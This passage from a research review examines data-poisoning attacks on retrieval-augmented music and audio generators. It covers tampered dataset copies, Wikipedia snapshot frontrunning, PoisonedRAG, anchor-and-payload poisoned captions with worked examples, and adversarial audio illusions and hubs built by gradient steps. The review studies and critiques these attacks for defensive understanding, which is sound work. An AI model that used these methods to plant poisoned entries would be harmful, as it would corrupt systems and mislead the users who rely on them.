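Buying expired domains would not work against MusicCaps, AudioCaps or AudioSet, because all their links lead to YouTube. Uploading a doctored copy of a listed video would not work either, because the copy gets a new ID that is not in the list. The attacker would have to be the original uploader, or take over that person's account, and then change the sound of the existing video. Trimming the video might be enough, because the lists identify a clip by its position in the video. Cutting 30 seconds from the start,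 for example, would make the same entry point to a different passage. The attacker could choose which existing passage the entry points to, but could not insert new sound this way.

Even a successful change to a YouTube clip would affect only some generators. The systems of Gonzales and Rudzicz and of Wen and colleagues use text from MusicCaps, which stays the same whatever happens on YouTube. The sound generators that take in recordings would be affected only if the operator downloaded the clip after the change.

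Since the study came out, the maintainers of six of the image datasets have added hashes, which are short fingerprints that show whether a file has changed. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such lists. The check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of these matched the originals exactly. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. Google publishes a hash of AudioSet's file of numerical features, but this does not protect audio that an operator downloads from YouTube.

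### Copies that replace dead links

For lists of YouTube clips, a more common problem is that videos disappear. aac-datasets, an unofficial loader for AudioCaps, downloads the clips from YouTube. Its documentation for the *aac_datasets.datasets.audiocaps module* shows 465 of 495 validation clips and 913 of 975 test clips, so about 6% of each set is missing.

Operators can avoid this trouble by using a copy that someone else has downloaded. One copy of *AudioSet* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, includes the audio. Its balanced training set has 18,685 clips, compared with 22,176 in Google's list, and its test set is smaller by a similar proportion.

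Such copies are useful, but their publishers have more power than any other outsider in the chain. They can change every recording and caption, whereas an attacker who takes over a YouTube account can change one recording. The attacker would only need an account on a hosting site and a copy that people prefer to the original, perhaps because it is complete and easy to load. A few altered pairs among thousands would be hard to spot.

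A dataset's documentation does not prove where the data came from, because anyone can copy the documentation too. Another Hugging Face account has republished Google's dataset card for MusicCaps under an unrelated name. An operator could check the captions in such a copy against Google's original file. There is no official audio, so to check the recordings, the operator would have to download the clips from YouTube again, which is impossible for videos that no longer exist.

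Publishing a dataset is also the most plausible way to carry out the attack that Wen and colleagues describe. An attacker could release an "extended" MusicCaps with extra music-caption pairs, or a new collection that operators merge with the original. Either would fit the researchers' assumption that the victim gathers music and captions from public sources.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues describe another attack for collections that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but many datasets use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. If a bad edit is live when the snapshot is taken, it stays in that snapshot even after an editor removes it from the site. The researchers call this frontrunning because the attacker makes the edit just before the snapshot.

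The attacker has to know when the snapshot will reach a particular article. Wikipedia works through its articles in the same order and at about the same speed each time, so the previous run gives a good estimate:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev).

Here t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, tᵢ is the moment it reaches article i, and "prev" marks the same times in the previous run. If the last snapshot reached an article 14 hours after it started, the attacker can expect the next one to reach it after about 14 hours too. Most of these predictions were within about half an hour of the actual time.

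A malicious edit fails if it arrives after the snapshot or if an editor removes it before the snapshot. Allowing for both, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in the English Wikipedia. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers used only public records and made no edits, and they note that bans and limits on editing would reduce these shares. They suggested that Wikipedia take its snapshots in random order, or hold each one back and apply later corrections before releasing it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness.

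Frontrunning would not work against MusicCaps or AudioSet, which are finished lists that the public cannot edit. It is less clear whether it would work against Freesound. Moderators there review a new sound before it appears, so an attacker cannot post a bad one and hope someone downloads it before anyone notices. However, the moderators' standard replies direct uploaders to a page where they can edit their descriptions. If such edits take effect without another review, an attacker could get a sound approved with an ordinary description, then change the description just before an operator collects the data.

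The attacker would still need to know when that happens, which would be easy if an operator downloaded new sounds at the same hour every week. Freesound's *New “Generative AI preferences” panel* mentions regularly updated data packs for model developers, and a predictable schedule for these would also help an attacker.

### Loading and indexing the entries

The operator is the last person who can stop a bad entry. In the research systems, the operator's checks, if any, concern quality or legal restrictions. Gonzales and Rudzicz drop phrases about poor audio quality, and Yang and colleagues say they filtered AudioSet to comply with "several rules and restrictions".

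Recordings are even less likely to be checked when a generator can retrieve them without captions. Yang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both present it as an advantage that their systems can search large amounts of unlabelled audio from uncontrolled sources. However, labelling is when a person listens to each recording, so a system that does not need labels can take in millions of clips that nobody has heard. Zhao and colleagues used Freesound as part of their database, so their generator could already retrieve sounds uploaded by the public.

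During indexing, the retriever computes and stores an embedding for each entry. To change an embedding directly, an attacker would need access to the operator's computers or would have to get the operator to install a tampered retriever. Indexing also makes bad entries last longer, because if Freesound removes a sound, the operator's copy and its embedding remain until the operator updates the knowledge base. The operator therefore has to record where each entry came from, or a later warning about an uploader will be of little use.

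### Bad entries without an attacker

Many entries are wrong by accident. Google had experts check ten random clips for most AudioSet labels and found that a substantial number of the labels had poor accuracy. It began having clips re-rated, but only up to 1,000 per label, and according to its download page this work is about half finished. Common labels can have many more clips than that, so the large training set can differ substantially in quality from the smaller sets. A mislabelled clip affects a generator that searches by label or caption much as a planted clip does, except that nobody chose the effect.

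AI-generated music adds to the problem, and its volume is growing fast. The streaming service Deezer received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, or 34% of its new music (Deezer, 2025). It received 60,000 a day, or 39%, in January 2026 (Music Business Worldwide, *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*) and almost 75,000, or 44%, by April (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). Deezer receives more AI-generated tracks in one day than Freesound received sounds of any kind in all of 2024.

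An AI-generated track can sound fine and have an accurate caption, but it becomes a bad entry when its description is wrong. Freesound warned in 2024 that AI-generated sounds might come with AI-written descriptions that are inaccurate or lack context. Its example was an artificial "crowd ambience in the streets of Barcelona", which users could mistake for a real recording of the city. Freesound also expects AI-generated sounds to be more alike than human recordings. A generator that retrieves them would be guided by patterns typical of other generators' output.

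Listening is a poor way to keep AI-generated tracks out. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music. Deezer uses software to detect AI-generated music. Freesound's upload form suggests that users tag AI-generated sounds, which depends on their honesty. However, a user who described the site's moderation process on its forum said that it rejects most AI music (Freesound, 2024).

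Money probably explains much of the difference between the two sites. Deezer classed 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 as fraudulent and stopped paying for them. Freesound does not pay its uploaders, and its team gave this as a reason why a flood of AI-generated sounds was unlikely there. The fraud on Deezer targets royalties, not retrieval systems, but it shows that people will upload music in bulk when they can profit. If a popular generator retrieved from a streaming catalogue and its output favoured certain artists or styles, some uploaders would have a commercial reason to write captions that make the retriever more likely to select their tracks.

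### How exposed are systems in use?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison image datasets. They searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator who served advertisements in place of the pictures. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed, but none of the several thousand domains they sampled looked malicious. These results are reassuring about two image datasets up to 2022, but they do not cover audio collections or knowledge bases, where an attacker would need far fewer entries and would leave fewer traces.

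For music, Wen and colleagues attacked a system they had built from MusicCaps, CLAP and the smallest version of MusicGen. It had no outside users. The five retrieval designs in the previous section are also research systems, even if some build on a company's generator, so commercial products do not necessarily share their weaknesses.

How exposed a commercial service is depends on whether it retrieves at all and who can write to its sources. If a company retrieves only from recordings its own staff have chosen and captioned, outsiders have little opportunity to add a bad entry. A company that loads a ready-made copy of a public dataset has to trust whoever made the copy. A service that keeps adding uploads from the public would be the most exposed, because an attacker could try again after every rejection.

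## Can a few planted captions change the music?

A few planted captions changed the music in the only published test on music. Wen and colleagues planted five captions for each of 50 requests, and the generated music moved clearly towards styles that had not been requested. However, they measured this only with CLAP and reported no listening test, so it is uncertain whether the music became unsettling, which was the aim of the attack.

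### The text attack it builds on

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) attacks systems that retrieve texts to help a language model answer questions. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and plants texts meant to make the system give that answer. The retriever must rank each planted text among the top k texts for the question, and the language model must give the false answer after reading it.

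These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer, while a passage that supports the false answer may not be similar enough to the question to be retrieved. To meet both conditions, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, then put the question in front of it. This required no access to the retriever.

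They planted five texts per question in a knowledge base of 2,681,468 genuine ones and retrieved five at a time. With PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, the system gave the false answer to 97% of 100 questions. The two halves did worse on their own:

| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved texts | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| Passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question followed by passage | 96% | 97% |

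On HotpotQA, another set of questions, the passage alone succeeded every time because the retriever nearly always found it without the copied question. An attacker therefore needs to add the question only when the passage would not otherwise rank in the top-k.

Later tests were less favourable to attackers. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 13 attacks on text systems in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The attacks worked well on standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions of them. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), systems built on Anthropic's Claude models resisted attacks markedly better than others in this benchmark.

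### An anchor and a payload

In the music version, the attacker can add captioned recordings to public sources from which the operator later collects data. The attacker cannot see the knowledge base, the retriever or the generator, but knows what the user will ask for and can plant several captions for that request.

Each poisoned caption has two parts, one for each of Zou and colleagues' conditions:

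c = c_anchor(q) ‖ c_payload(t).

Here q is the user's request, t is the style the attacker wants instead, and ‖ joins two texts. The anchor restates the purpose of the request, for example "calm study music", so the retriever selects the caption. The payload steers the music by describing how the target style sounds, for example "hollow reverberant space" or "detuned sustained tones". Wen and colleagues prefer these descriptions to labels like "spooky" because they expect music generators to follow concrete acoustic details more reliably.

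A stronger payload steers the music further but also makes the caption less similar to the request. Wen and colleagues express this trade-off as a sum to maximise:

R(c; q) + λ S(c; t).

R measures how plausibly the caption matches the request, S measures how strongly it steers the music towards the target, and λ sets the weight of S relative to R.

The choice of target can ease the trade-off. Rock would spoil a request for calm study music, but it is also fast, dense and loud, so a caption that described it would look very different from the request. Spooky music defeats the purpose of the request too, and it can be as slow and sparse as calm music. The attacker therefore looks for the target

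t* = argmax [Oppose(s, t) − Conflict(s, t)],

where s is the purpose of the request, Oppose is how strongly a style works against that purpose, and Conflict is how much the two differ acoustically. With invented scores, rock might get 0.7 for opposition and 0.8 for conflict, which gives −0.1. Spooky music might get 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.6, and lullabies 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0. The attacker would choose spooky music.

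These formulas explain the idea behind the attack, but the experiment was more informal. Wen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to propose the targets and write the captions. They give no values for λ or any of the scores.

### Sleep music and a dark drone

In the paper's example, a user asks for something "very slow and simple" that helps the mind shut down before sleep. The attacker's target is "ritualistic dark drone ambient". Both kinds of music can have continuous drones, a very slow tempo, little change in pitch and an emphasis on low frequencies. The five planted captions divide roughly as follows:

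| Caption | Anchor | Payload (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Very slow and simple, steady tones for sleep" | Long low tones, detuned layers with slow beating, no rhythm |
| 2 | "Slow simple sleep tones" | Continuous low tone, layers that drift against each other, no percussion |
| 3 | "Something slow and simple for shutting down" | Sustained low tones, beating between close pitches, slightly distorted drone |
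| 4 | None evident | Dense cluster of low drones, persistent rumble, slowly growing weight |
| 5 | "Very slow simple background for sleep" | Held tones, soft low end, slow drift, no pulse |

(Beating is the slow throb that two tones of nearly the same pitch produce together.)

The request has 15 words and the five captions have 122. If the system retrieves all five and appends them in full, the attacker has written 89% of the prompt.

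Most of these captions could pass as honest descriptions of sleep music. Long, low tones without a rhythm are a reasonable response to the request, and only a few details, such as the persistent rumble in the fourth caption, are clearly ominous. This might help the captions get past a reviewer, but it also makes the attack's success hard to judge, because a user who gets a soft, low drone may be happy with it.

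### What the experiment found

Wen and colleagues sampled 50 purposes for music, with one request and five planted captions for each. Their knowledge base held the 5,521 captions of MusicCaps, without the keyword lists. They used CLAP to compare each request with the captions, then generated music from the request and the k most similar captions with MusicGen-small, the smallest version of MusicGen. They did this with and without the planted captions and measured the CLAP similarity of the music to the request and to the target style.

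| k | Planted captions among those retrieved (average) | Similarity to the target, clean → poisoned | Similarity to the request, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 of 3 | 0.28 → 0.48 | 0.33 → 0.28 |
| 5 | 4.5 of 5 | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.31 → 0.27 |
| 10 | 4.7 of 10 | 0.21 → 0.41 | 0.29 → 0.30 |

The retriever returned almost all of the planted captions. Over the 50 requests, they filled 147 of the 150 places with k = 3, 227 of the 250 with k = 5, and 236 of the 500 with k = 10. Only 14 of the 250 planted captions missed the top ten. However, the knowledge base was only about 1/500 the size of the one that Zou and colleagues attacked, and it may have contained few genuine captions about sleep or study to compete with the planted ones.

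The music's similarity to the target rose by 0.20 at every k. Wen and colleagues say it nearly doubled, which is accurate for k = 10, but the increase was 71% for k = 3 and 80% for k = 5. More importantly, the clean music was slightly closer to the request than to the target, while the poisoned music was closer to the target by 0.11 to 0.20.

Wen and colleagues also say that the similarity to the request stayed largely unchanged, and that the attack would therefore be hard to detect by checking relevance. The similarity stayed roughly the same with k = 10, but it fell by 0.05 with k = 3 and 0.04 with k = 5. They report only averages, so a modest effect on all 50 requests and a drastic effect on half of them could produce the same table.

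Most surprisingly, similarity to the target rose as much with k = 10 as with k = 3, even though just over half of the captions retrieved at k = 10 were genuine. Text systems seem to behave differently. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. This may be because a factual question has a single answer, so a language model has to follow one group of texts, whereas a music generator can blend everything in its prompt. The genuine captions probably also described various styles, while the planted ones all pushed the music toward the target. Order could matter too, because 227 of the 236 planted captions were in the top five, ahead of most of the genuine ones. Wen and colleagues did not test these explanations.

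### The target style or just more detail?

The clean and poisoned prompts differed in more than their target style. In the clean condition, MusicGen received captions that musicians had written about unrelated YouTube clips. Even the closest match for a request about sleep might mention a singer or a noisy recording. In the poisoned condition, a language model had written most of the captions for the attack. These contained almost nothing but acoustic detail and were largely consistent with each other.

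Any such set of captions would probably have pulled the music towards slow, low, sustained sounds. The attacker's chosen target, "dark drone", shares these sounds, so the music would score higher for it even if the captions' author had only wanted to help the user sleep.

A fair control would use harmless captions with the same amount of detail. The same language model could write five captions for pleasant sleep music with the same drones and slow tempo, and the researchers could measure how similar the resulting music was to the dark target. Suppose the similarity with k = 5 was 0.40 for these harmless captions, compared with 0.25 for the clean music and 0.45 for the poisoned music. Then only 0.05 of the 0.20 increase would be due to the hostile part of the attack. If the similarity for the harmless captions was 0.27 instead, the hostile part would account for 0.18 of the increase. Without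 this control, the experiment shows that planted captions can change the music, but not how much of the change is harmful.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the anchors matter, because Wen and colleagues did not test the two halves of their texts separately, as Zou and colleagues did. In describing their method, Wen and colleagues recommend anchors such as "calm study music" or "relaxing background music". However, their instructions for the language model, printed in an appendix, rule out words that name a mood, genre or intent, including "calm" and "relaxing". In the sleep example, the model followed this rule only in part. Four captions mention sleep or shutting down, and the fourth has no evident anchor.

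If the published example is typical, the attack may not need anchors as much as its design suggests. Each of the 50 requests would have had one planted caption without an anchor. Only 14 planted captions missed the top ten, so the retriever would have found at least 36 of those 50. Acoustic words that suit the request, such as "slow", might be enough to get a caption retrieved. This would resemble the HotpotQA result, where the passages did not need the question in front of them. But this calculation relies on a single example, and the other 49 sets of captions may be different.

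The advantage of acoustic details over a plain label is also untested. Wen and colleagues note that their two-part captions make the two kinds of payload easy to compare, but they report no comparison.

### CLAP as both retriever and judge

The experiment used CLAP both to retrieve captions and to score the music, so both steps may share the same errors. A language model wrote the planted captions without using CLAP, which makes the problem less serious than if the attacker had tuned them to CLAP. Tuned captions could have raised the score without a matching change in the sound.

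One weakness, which Cheng and Lerch found, is that the embedding depends mostly on which words a caption contains. In all four models they tested, swapping a property between two instruments moved a caption's embedding by a median of at most 0.030 (measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity), while the captions of other recordings were at least 0.37 away.

This could explain why an anchor works even when the payload does not suit it. The words "for sleep" bring a caption closer to a request about sleep, whatever the other words describe. But Cheng and Lerch tested short captions about two instruments, so their result does not directly cover captions like those of Wen and colleagues.

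The same weakness affects the scoring. In another test, Cheng and Lerch used pairs of mixes that differed only in which of two instruments entered first. The four models chose the correct caption 50% to 54% of the time, which is about chance. They may be just as bad at detecting other changes over time, such as the slowly growing weight in the fourth sleep caption, which could be what makes a drone oppressive.

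Evidence on how well CLAP agrees with listeners is mixed. For single pairs of a text and a general sound, Takano and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.28 between CLAP scores and listeners' judgements, which fell to 0.16 among pairs that listeners considered good matches. In the songwriting study *Amuse* (2024), differences in CLAP score agreed with listeners' judgements 48.67% of the time, no better than chance, although the researchers suspected that CLAP could not handle their synthetic audio.

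CLAP scores are more reliable when averaged. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak et al., 2025) reports 15,600 comparisons of short clips by more than 2,500 people. In half of them, listeners chose which of two clips better matched a description. When the researchers averaged the results for each of 12 music models, CLAP versions trained on music ranked the models much as the listeners did.

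This more favourable result is partly relevant because Wen and colleagues also report averages. But Grötschla and colleagues compared different models, some far better than others, whereas Wen and colleagues compared two sets of prompts for the same model. Wen and colleagues also cite the original CLAP, not a version trained on music. Still, an average rise of 0.20 at all three values of k is hard to dismiss as measurement error. The planted captions very probably changed the sound, but it is much less certain that they made it darker to human ears.

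### Would listeners find the music unsettling?

*AImoclips* (Go, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested how well generated music conveys emotions. Six systems, including the medium-sized MusicGen, made instrumental clips from single words such as "calm", "gloomy" or "scared". Then 111 people rated 991 clips for pleasantness and arousal (how relaxed or stirred up the music sounded).

Listeners could easily tell relaxed clips from excited ones. Among the relaxed clips, however, those meant to be pleasant ("relaxed", "calm", "tranquil") overlapped heavily in pleasantness with those meant to be unpleasant ("sad", "gloomy", "dull"). Even openly asking for gloomy music did not reliably produce less pleasant music than asking for calm music.

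The targets that are easiest to retrieve may be the least frightening. To stay retrievable, the attack favours targets as slow and sparse as calm music, but generators convey unpleasantness least clearly in such music. The systems conveyed anger, anxiety and fear more accurately, but music that expresses these emotions tends to be agitated, so its description would conflict with a request for sleep music. A detailed payload could still work better than the single words used in this study, but only a listening test could show whether it does.

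Such a test would also have to include clean music for comparison, because clips from the four open models, including MusicGen, sounded less pleasant than intended even without an attack. Some users who ask for calm music will get something gloomy even if nobody has tampered with the system.

The choice of generator also matters. In comparisons by Grötschla and colleagues, listeners liked MusicGen-small about as much as MusicGen-medium, so the small version is not an outlier within its family. But they preferred the commercial services Suno and Udio to all versions of MusicGen, and Suno v3.5 followed descriptions best. A generator that follows its prompt more closely might also follow a planted caption more closely. However, a service may first have a language model rewrite the prompt, which could tone down the odd details. Wen and colleagues' set-up had no rewriting step or defence. As of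 December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication or a test on another generator.

### What if the attacker does not know the request?

Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the request in advance, and their experiment gave the attack a further advantage. According to the appendix, the language model wrote the request and its five captions together, so the captions could repeat the user's wording. In the sleep example, "slow and simple" appears in the request and in two of the captions, and "shut down" in the request becomes "shutting down" in the captions. The researchers did not test whether the same captions would be retrieved for a differently worded request, such as "music to doze off to".

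Attacks on text systems often make the same assumption. In *InceptionRAG* (September 2026), the attacker selects the target questions in advance. *UniC-RAG* (2025) loosens this assumption by grouping questions so that one planted text can work for a whole group, but the attacker still chooses the questions.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call the assumption unrealistic and do without it. They attack systems in which a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, serves as the query. The system retrieves similar images with their reports, and a language model uses these to answer questions or make a diagnosis. The attacker does not know the query but needs a sample of the database, which the researchers say an attacker can obtain by using the system. The attack has four steps:

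1. The attacker sorts the sample into 40 clusters of similar images.
2. For each cluster, the attacker averages the embeddings of the 50 images nearest to its centre. This average stands in for the unknown queries.
3. The attacker picks a suitable image for each cluster and alters it slightly, so that its embedding moves towards the average.
4. A language model rewrites the image's report to make it wrong but plausible, for instance by turning an "acute" finding into a "chronic" one.

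The attack thus relies on the altered image as an anchor and the false report as its payload. When the researchers left out either the image alteration or the false report, the systems largely recovered.

The 40 planted entries made up less than 1% of the database and lowered performance by 8.78% on average. On yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, scored from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect answers, GPT-4o scored 89.64% with a clean database and 77.88% under attack with one common retriever. Its score was 61.50% on the queries for which the system had retrieved a planted entry. GPT-5, a stronger model, scored 93.90%, 91.96% and 87.44% in the same three cases.

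The attack's main difficulty was getting its entries retrieved. In a case study, altering the images raised the share of queries with a hit in the top five from 0.01% to 5%. Wen and colleagues' captions made up 91% of the top five results. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but an attacker who has to guess the request will probably do much worse than the music results suggest.

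The medical method would not transfer directly to captions. Getting a sample would be easy, since MusicCaps is public. But in the medical systems, the queries and the entries are the same kind of image, so the clusters show what future queries will look like. Music requests tend to name a purpose, while captions describe a sound. A cluster of captions about acoustic guitars reveals little about what people type when they want to relax. (An altered recording could take the place of the altered image in systems that search by sound.)

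An attacker's guesses might work better for short, vague music requests than for medical images. Many people want music for the same few purposes, so an attacker could plausibly anticipate a request like "calm music for studying". A retriever that compares meanings should also return a well-made caption for other wordings of the same request. Testing this would take little compute, because it only requires running new wordings through the retriever, without generating music.

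### From a dark drone to mental damage

In *Mental Damage*, Wen and colleagues mention therapy as one use an attacker might target. They warn that such attacks could replace the intended audio with harmful or inappropriate content, disrupt creative work, and create reputational and safety risks.

The experiment did not measure any of these harms, including effects on mood, sleep or concentration, and no patients took part. For the attack to harm someone's mental state, the person would have to notice the change, find it disturbing and keep listening long enough to be affected. Most users who dislike a clip can stop it. People who are falling asleep, or patients whose therapist controls the music, are less able to, so the concern about them is reasonable but still speculative.

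The claim about creative work is closer to what the experiment measured. A person who wants calm background music for a video and keeps getting low drones loses time, even if the drones don't frighten anyone. An attacker with a commercial motive would only need to steer requests for study music towards a particular style, which is the kind of shift the planted captions produced.

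## Can a tampered recording get itself retrieved, and what would it do?

Some audio generators compare the request directly with the sound of each recording, without using captions, so an attacker would have to plant a recording that ranks highly for requests it does not suit. Experiments on audio search show that a slight alteration can make a recording match a randomly chosen caption, and that a single altered clip can rank first for more than half of all requests.

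What the generator would then produce is much less certain. Wen and colleagues planted captions rather than recordings, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have published a test that follows an altered recording through to the generated sound. The closest experiments used image generators.

### Moving a sound towards the wrong text

An encoder turns a recording into an embedding, so changing the recording also changes the embedding. An attacker can look for a change that moves the embedding towards a chosen text. For a recording x and a text y, the attacker maximises

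cos(f(x + δ), g(y)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here f is the sound encoder and g is the text encoder. The list δ holds one small change for each number in the recording, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, call the altered recording an adversarial illusion. It sounds similar to the original to a person, but its embedding is close to that of the attacker's text.

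They find δ with a standard method called projected gradient descent:

1. Compute the similarity between the recording and the target text.
2. Work out for each number in the recording whether raising or lowering it would increase the similarity.
3. Shift every number slightly in the better direction.
4. Trim any change that exceeds ε, then start again.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues repeated this 7,500 times per recording. Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. At 48,000 samples per second, a ten-second clip has 480,000 samples. If changing one sample raised the similarity by just 0.000001, changing all of them could raise it by 0.48. (Real encoders do not add up effects this neatly, which is why the method takes many small steps.)

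To test audio search, the researchers took 100 recordings from AudioCaps, altered each one to match a randomly chosen caption, and checked whether it retrieved that caption first. They attacked two models that embed sound, text and images in one space. ImageBind learned to connect sound with text only through images, while AudioCLIP's training included sounds paired with text.

| Largest change (ε) | ImageBind: target ranked first | ImageBind: similarity to target | AudioCLIP: target ranked first | AudioCLIP: similarity to target |
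|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0.02 | 0% | 0.08 |
| 0.005 | 1% | 0.13 | 90% | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 48% | 0.33 | 95% | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.86 | 99% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.96 | 99% | 0.49 |

With ImageBind, genuine recordings had an average similarity of only 0.21 to their correct captions, and the correct caption ranked first 13% of the time. At a bound of 0.05, altered recordings were about four times as similar to the wrong captions as genuine recordings were to the correct ones.

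This result applies less directly to generators for two reasons. First, the researchers used a recording to search for captions, whereas a generator uses text to search for recordings. High similarity helps in both directions, but in a generator the altered clip has to be more similar to the text than every other recording in the knowledge base. Second, the researchers altered spectrograms, which are pictures of how loud each frequency is over time, because ImageBind takes those as input. An attacker has to upload sound, and converting an altered spectrogram back into sound might lose some of the change. The AudioCLIP test is closer to a real upload because it used an altered waveform.

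### Can people hear the change?

If samples run from −1 to 1, as is common, a bound of 0.05 allows noise up to 5% of full scale, which is 26 decibels below the maximum. A loud rock track would probably mask that noise, but in a quiet piano piece it could be as loud as the softer notes. With AudioCLIP, a bound of 0.005, which is 20 decibels lower, was nearly as effective.

In a related attack on music, *MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) altered tracks so that software misjudged their genre or failed to recognise cover versions. Projected gradient descent succeeded 82% to 85% of the time, and listeners rated the altered tracks 3.1 and 3.2 out of 5. The paper's own method finds the passages that most affect the software's output and has a generative model rewrite only those. It succeeded 93% of the time and scored 4.0 for cover versions and 3.8 for genres. A better method can therefore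 make the change less noticeable, but these attacks only had to cause some error, which is easier than making a track match a particular text.

The person who asks for music never hears the retrieved clip, so audible noise in it matters mainly if a moderator listens to the upload or the generator copies the noise into its output.

### One recording for many requests

An illusion is made to match one exact text, and attackers rarely know the exact wording of a request. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, tested what happens when attackers know only the general subject. In a search between sound and text, with a bound of 0.01, ordinary illusions succeeded just 0.26% of the time. Zhang, Jha and colleagues had achieved 48% on ImageBind with the same bound and a known caption.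 The datasets differ, so the comparison is inexact, but knowing the wording clearly helps a great deal.

To match many likely texts at once, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues maximise the altered recording's average similarity to a set of captions on the subject, none of which appear in the test. This raised the attack's success rate for sound from 0.26% to 65%. They can also add a term that keeps the recording's embedding near those of ordinary recordings, so that it does not stand out. With an outlier check in place, the attack still succeeded 48% of the time.

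Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, take this further and aim at requests in general. Any large collection of embeddings tends to contain a few hubs, which are items that happen to lie close to many unrelated requests. The researchers make such hubs deliberately. They collect n sample requests, scale each embedding qᵢ to length 1, and compute the average:

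c = (1/n) Σ qᵢ / ‖qᵢ‖.

They then use the same method, with a bound of 0.05, to alter a recording so that its embedding moves towards c. The result is an adversarial hub. In one example, an altered recording of a barking dog matches "A classical concert", "Soothing jazz tunes" and "Funky disco beats".

For sound, they used 816 AudioCaps clips as the database and the clips' captions as requests. They made each hub from 100 sample requests, added one hub at a time, and averaged the results over 100 hubs.

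| | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ranked first | 52% | 58% |
| Hub in the top five | 71% | 78% |
| Hub in the top ten | 81% | 86% |
| Right clip ranked first, without → with hub | 10.6% → 7.3% | 6.2% → 2.5% |
| Right clip in the top ten, without → with hub | 43.7% → 40.5% | 31.8% → 30.6% |

Generators usually retrieve several entries, so the top-five and top-ten figures matter at least as much as the first-place figures. With k = 5, one altered clip among 817 would have reached the generator for about three quarters of all requests. An operator who checked only search quality might not notice, because the right clip appeared in the top ten almost as often as it did before the tampering.

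Neither model was good at finding the right clip even without an attack, but the image results suggest that more accurate search is vulnerable too. Without an attack, ImageBind ranked the right picture first for 48% of 25,000 captions, yet a single adversarial hub took first place for 85% of them. The most frequent natural hub came first for only 102 captions.

The size of the database may matter more. Yang and colleagues' audio generator searches more than 1.8 million clips, so some genuine clip is likely to match each request closely. A hub would then have to outrank much closer matches than it did among 816 clips. An attacker could plant many hubs, each for a different kind of request. Zhang, Suya and colleagues did not test hubs in an audio database of this size. Their audio result also covers only general sounds, because AudioCaps leaves out music.

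### Why search across text and sound is easier to fool

Embeddings of text and other media tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, which researchers call the modality gap. Even a picture or recording is therefore only moderately similar to its own caption. This makes an attack easier, because a planted item only has to score higher than these genuine matches.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues give the numbers for pictures in ImageBind:

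| Comparison | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A random picture and all captions | 0.014 |
| Two captions | 0.219 |
| Two pictures | 0.292 |
| A picture and its own caption | 0.311 |
| An adversarial hub and the captions | 0.392 |
| The centre of the captions and the captions | 0.454 |

The hub is closer to a typical caption (similarity 0.392) than that caption's own picture is (0.311), because the centre of a group is closer to its members, on average, than they are to one another. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity between the centre c and the captions is ‖c‖, and the average similarity between captions is ‖c‖². The captions' average similarity to one another is 0.219, so their average similarity to the centre should be about √0.219 ≈ 0.47, which is close to the measured 0.454.

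The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for CLAP. *Leveraging Audio-Only Data for Text-Queried Target Sound Extraction* (2024) reports an average similarity of about 0.4 between AudioCaps recordings and their captions in two widely used versions of CLAP, from LAION and Microsoft, even though both were trained on AudioCaps. Since 0.4² is 0.16, a sound at the centre of a group of requests would score higher than the typical genuine match whenever the requests' average similarity to one another is above 0.16. Requests on one theme, such as sleep music, probably exceed that easily. The estimate ignores unusually good genuine matches and assumes that an altered sound can get close to the centre. There appears to be no published test of adversarial hubs on these CLAP models.

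Hubs are less effective when the query and the stored items are in the same medium. When Zhang, Suya and colleagues used pictures to search for pictures, their hubs ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries but reached the top ten for 67% to 91%, though the database held only 200 pictures. If a service lets users search with a reference recording, a hub might therefore usually miss first place but still reach the generator when the service passes on ten results.

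### What does the attacker have to know?

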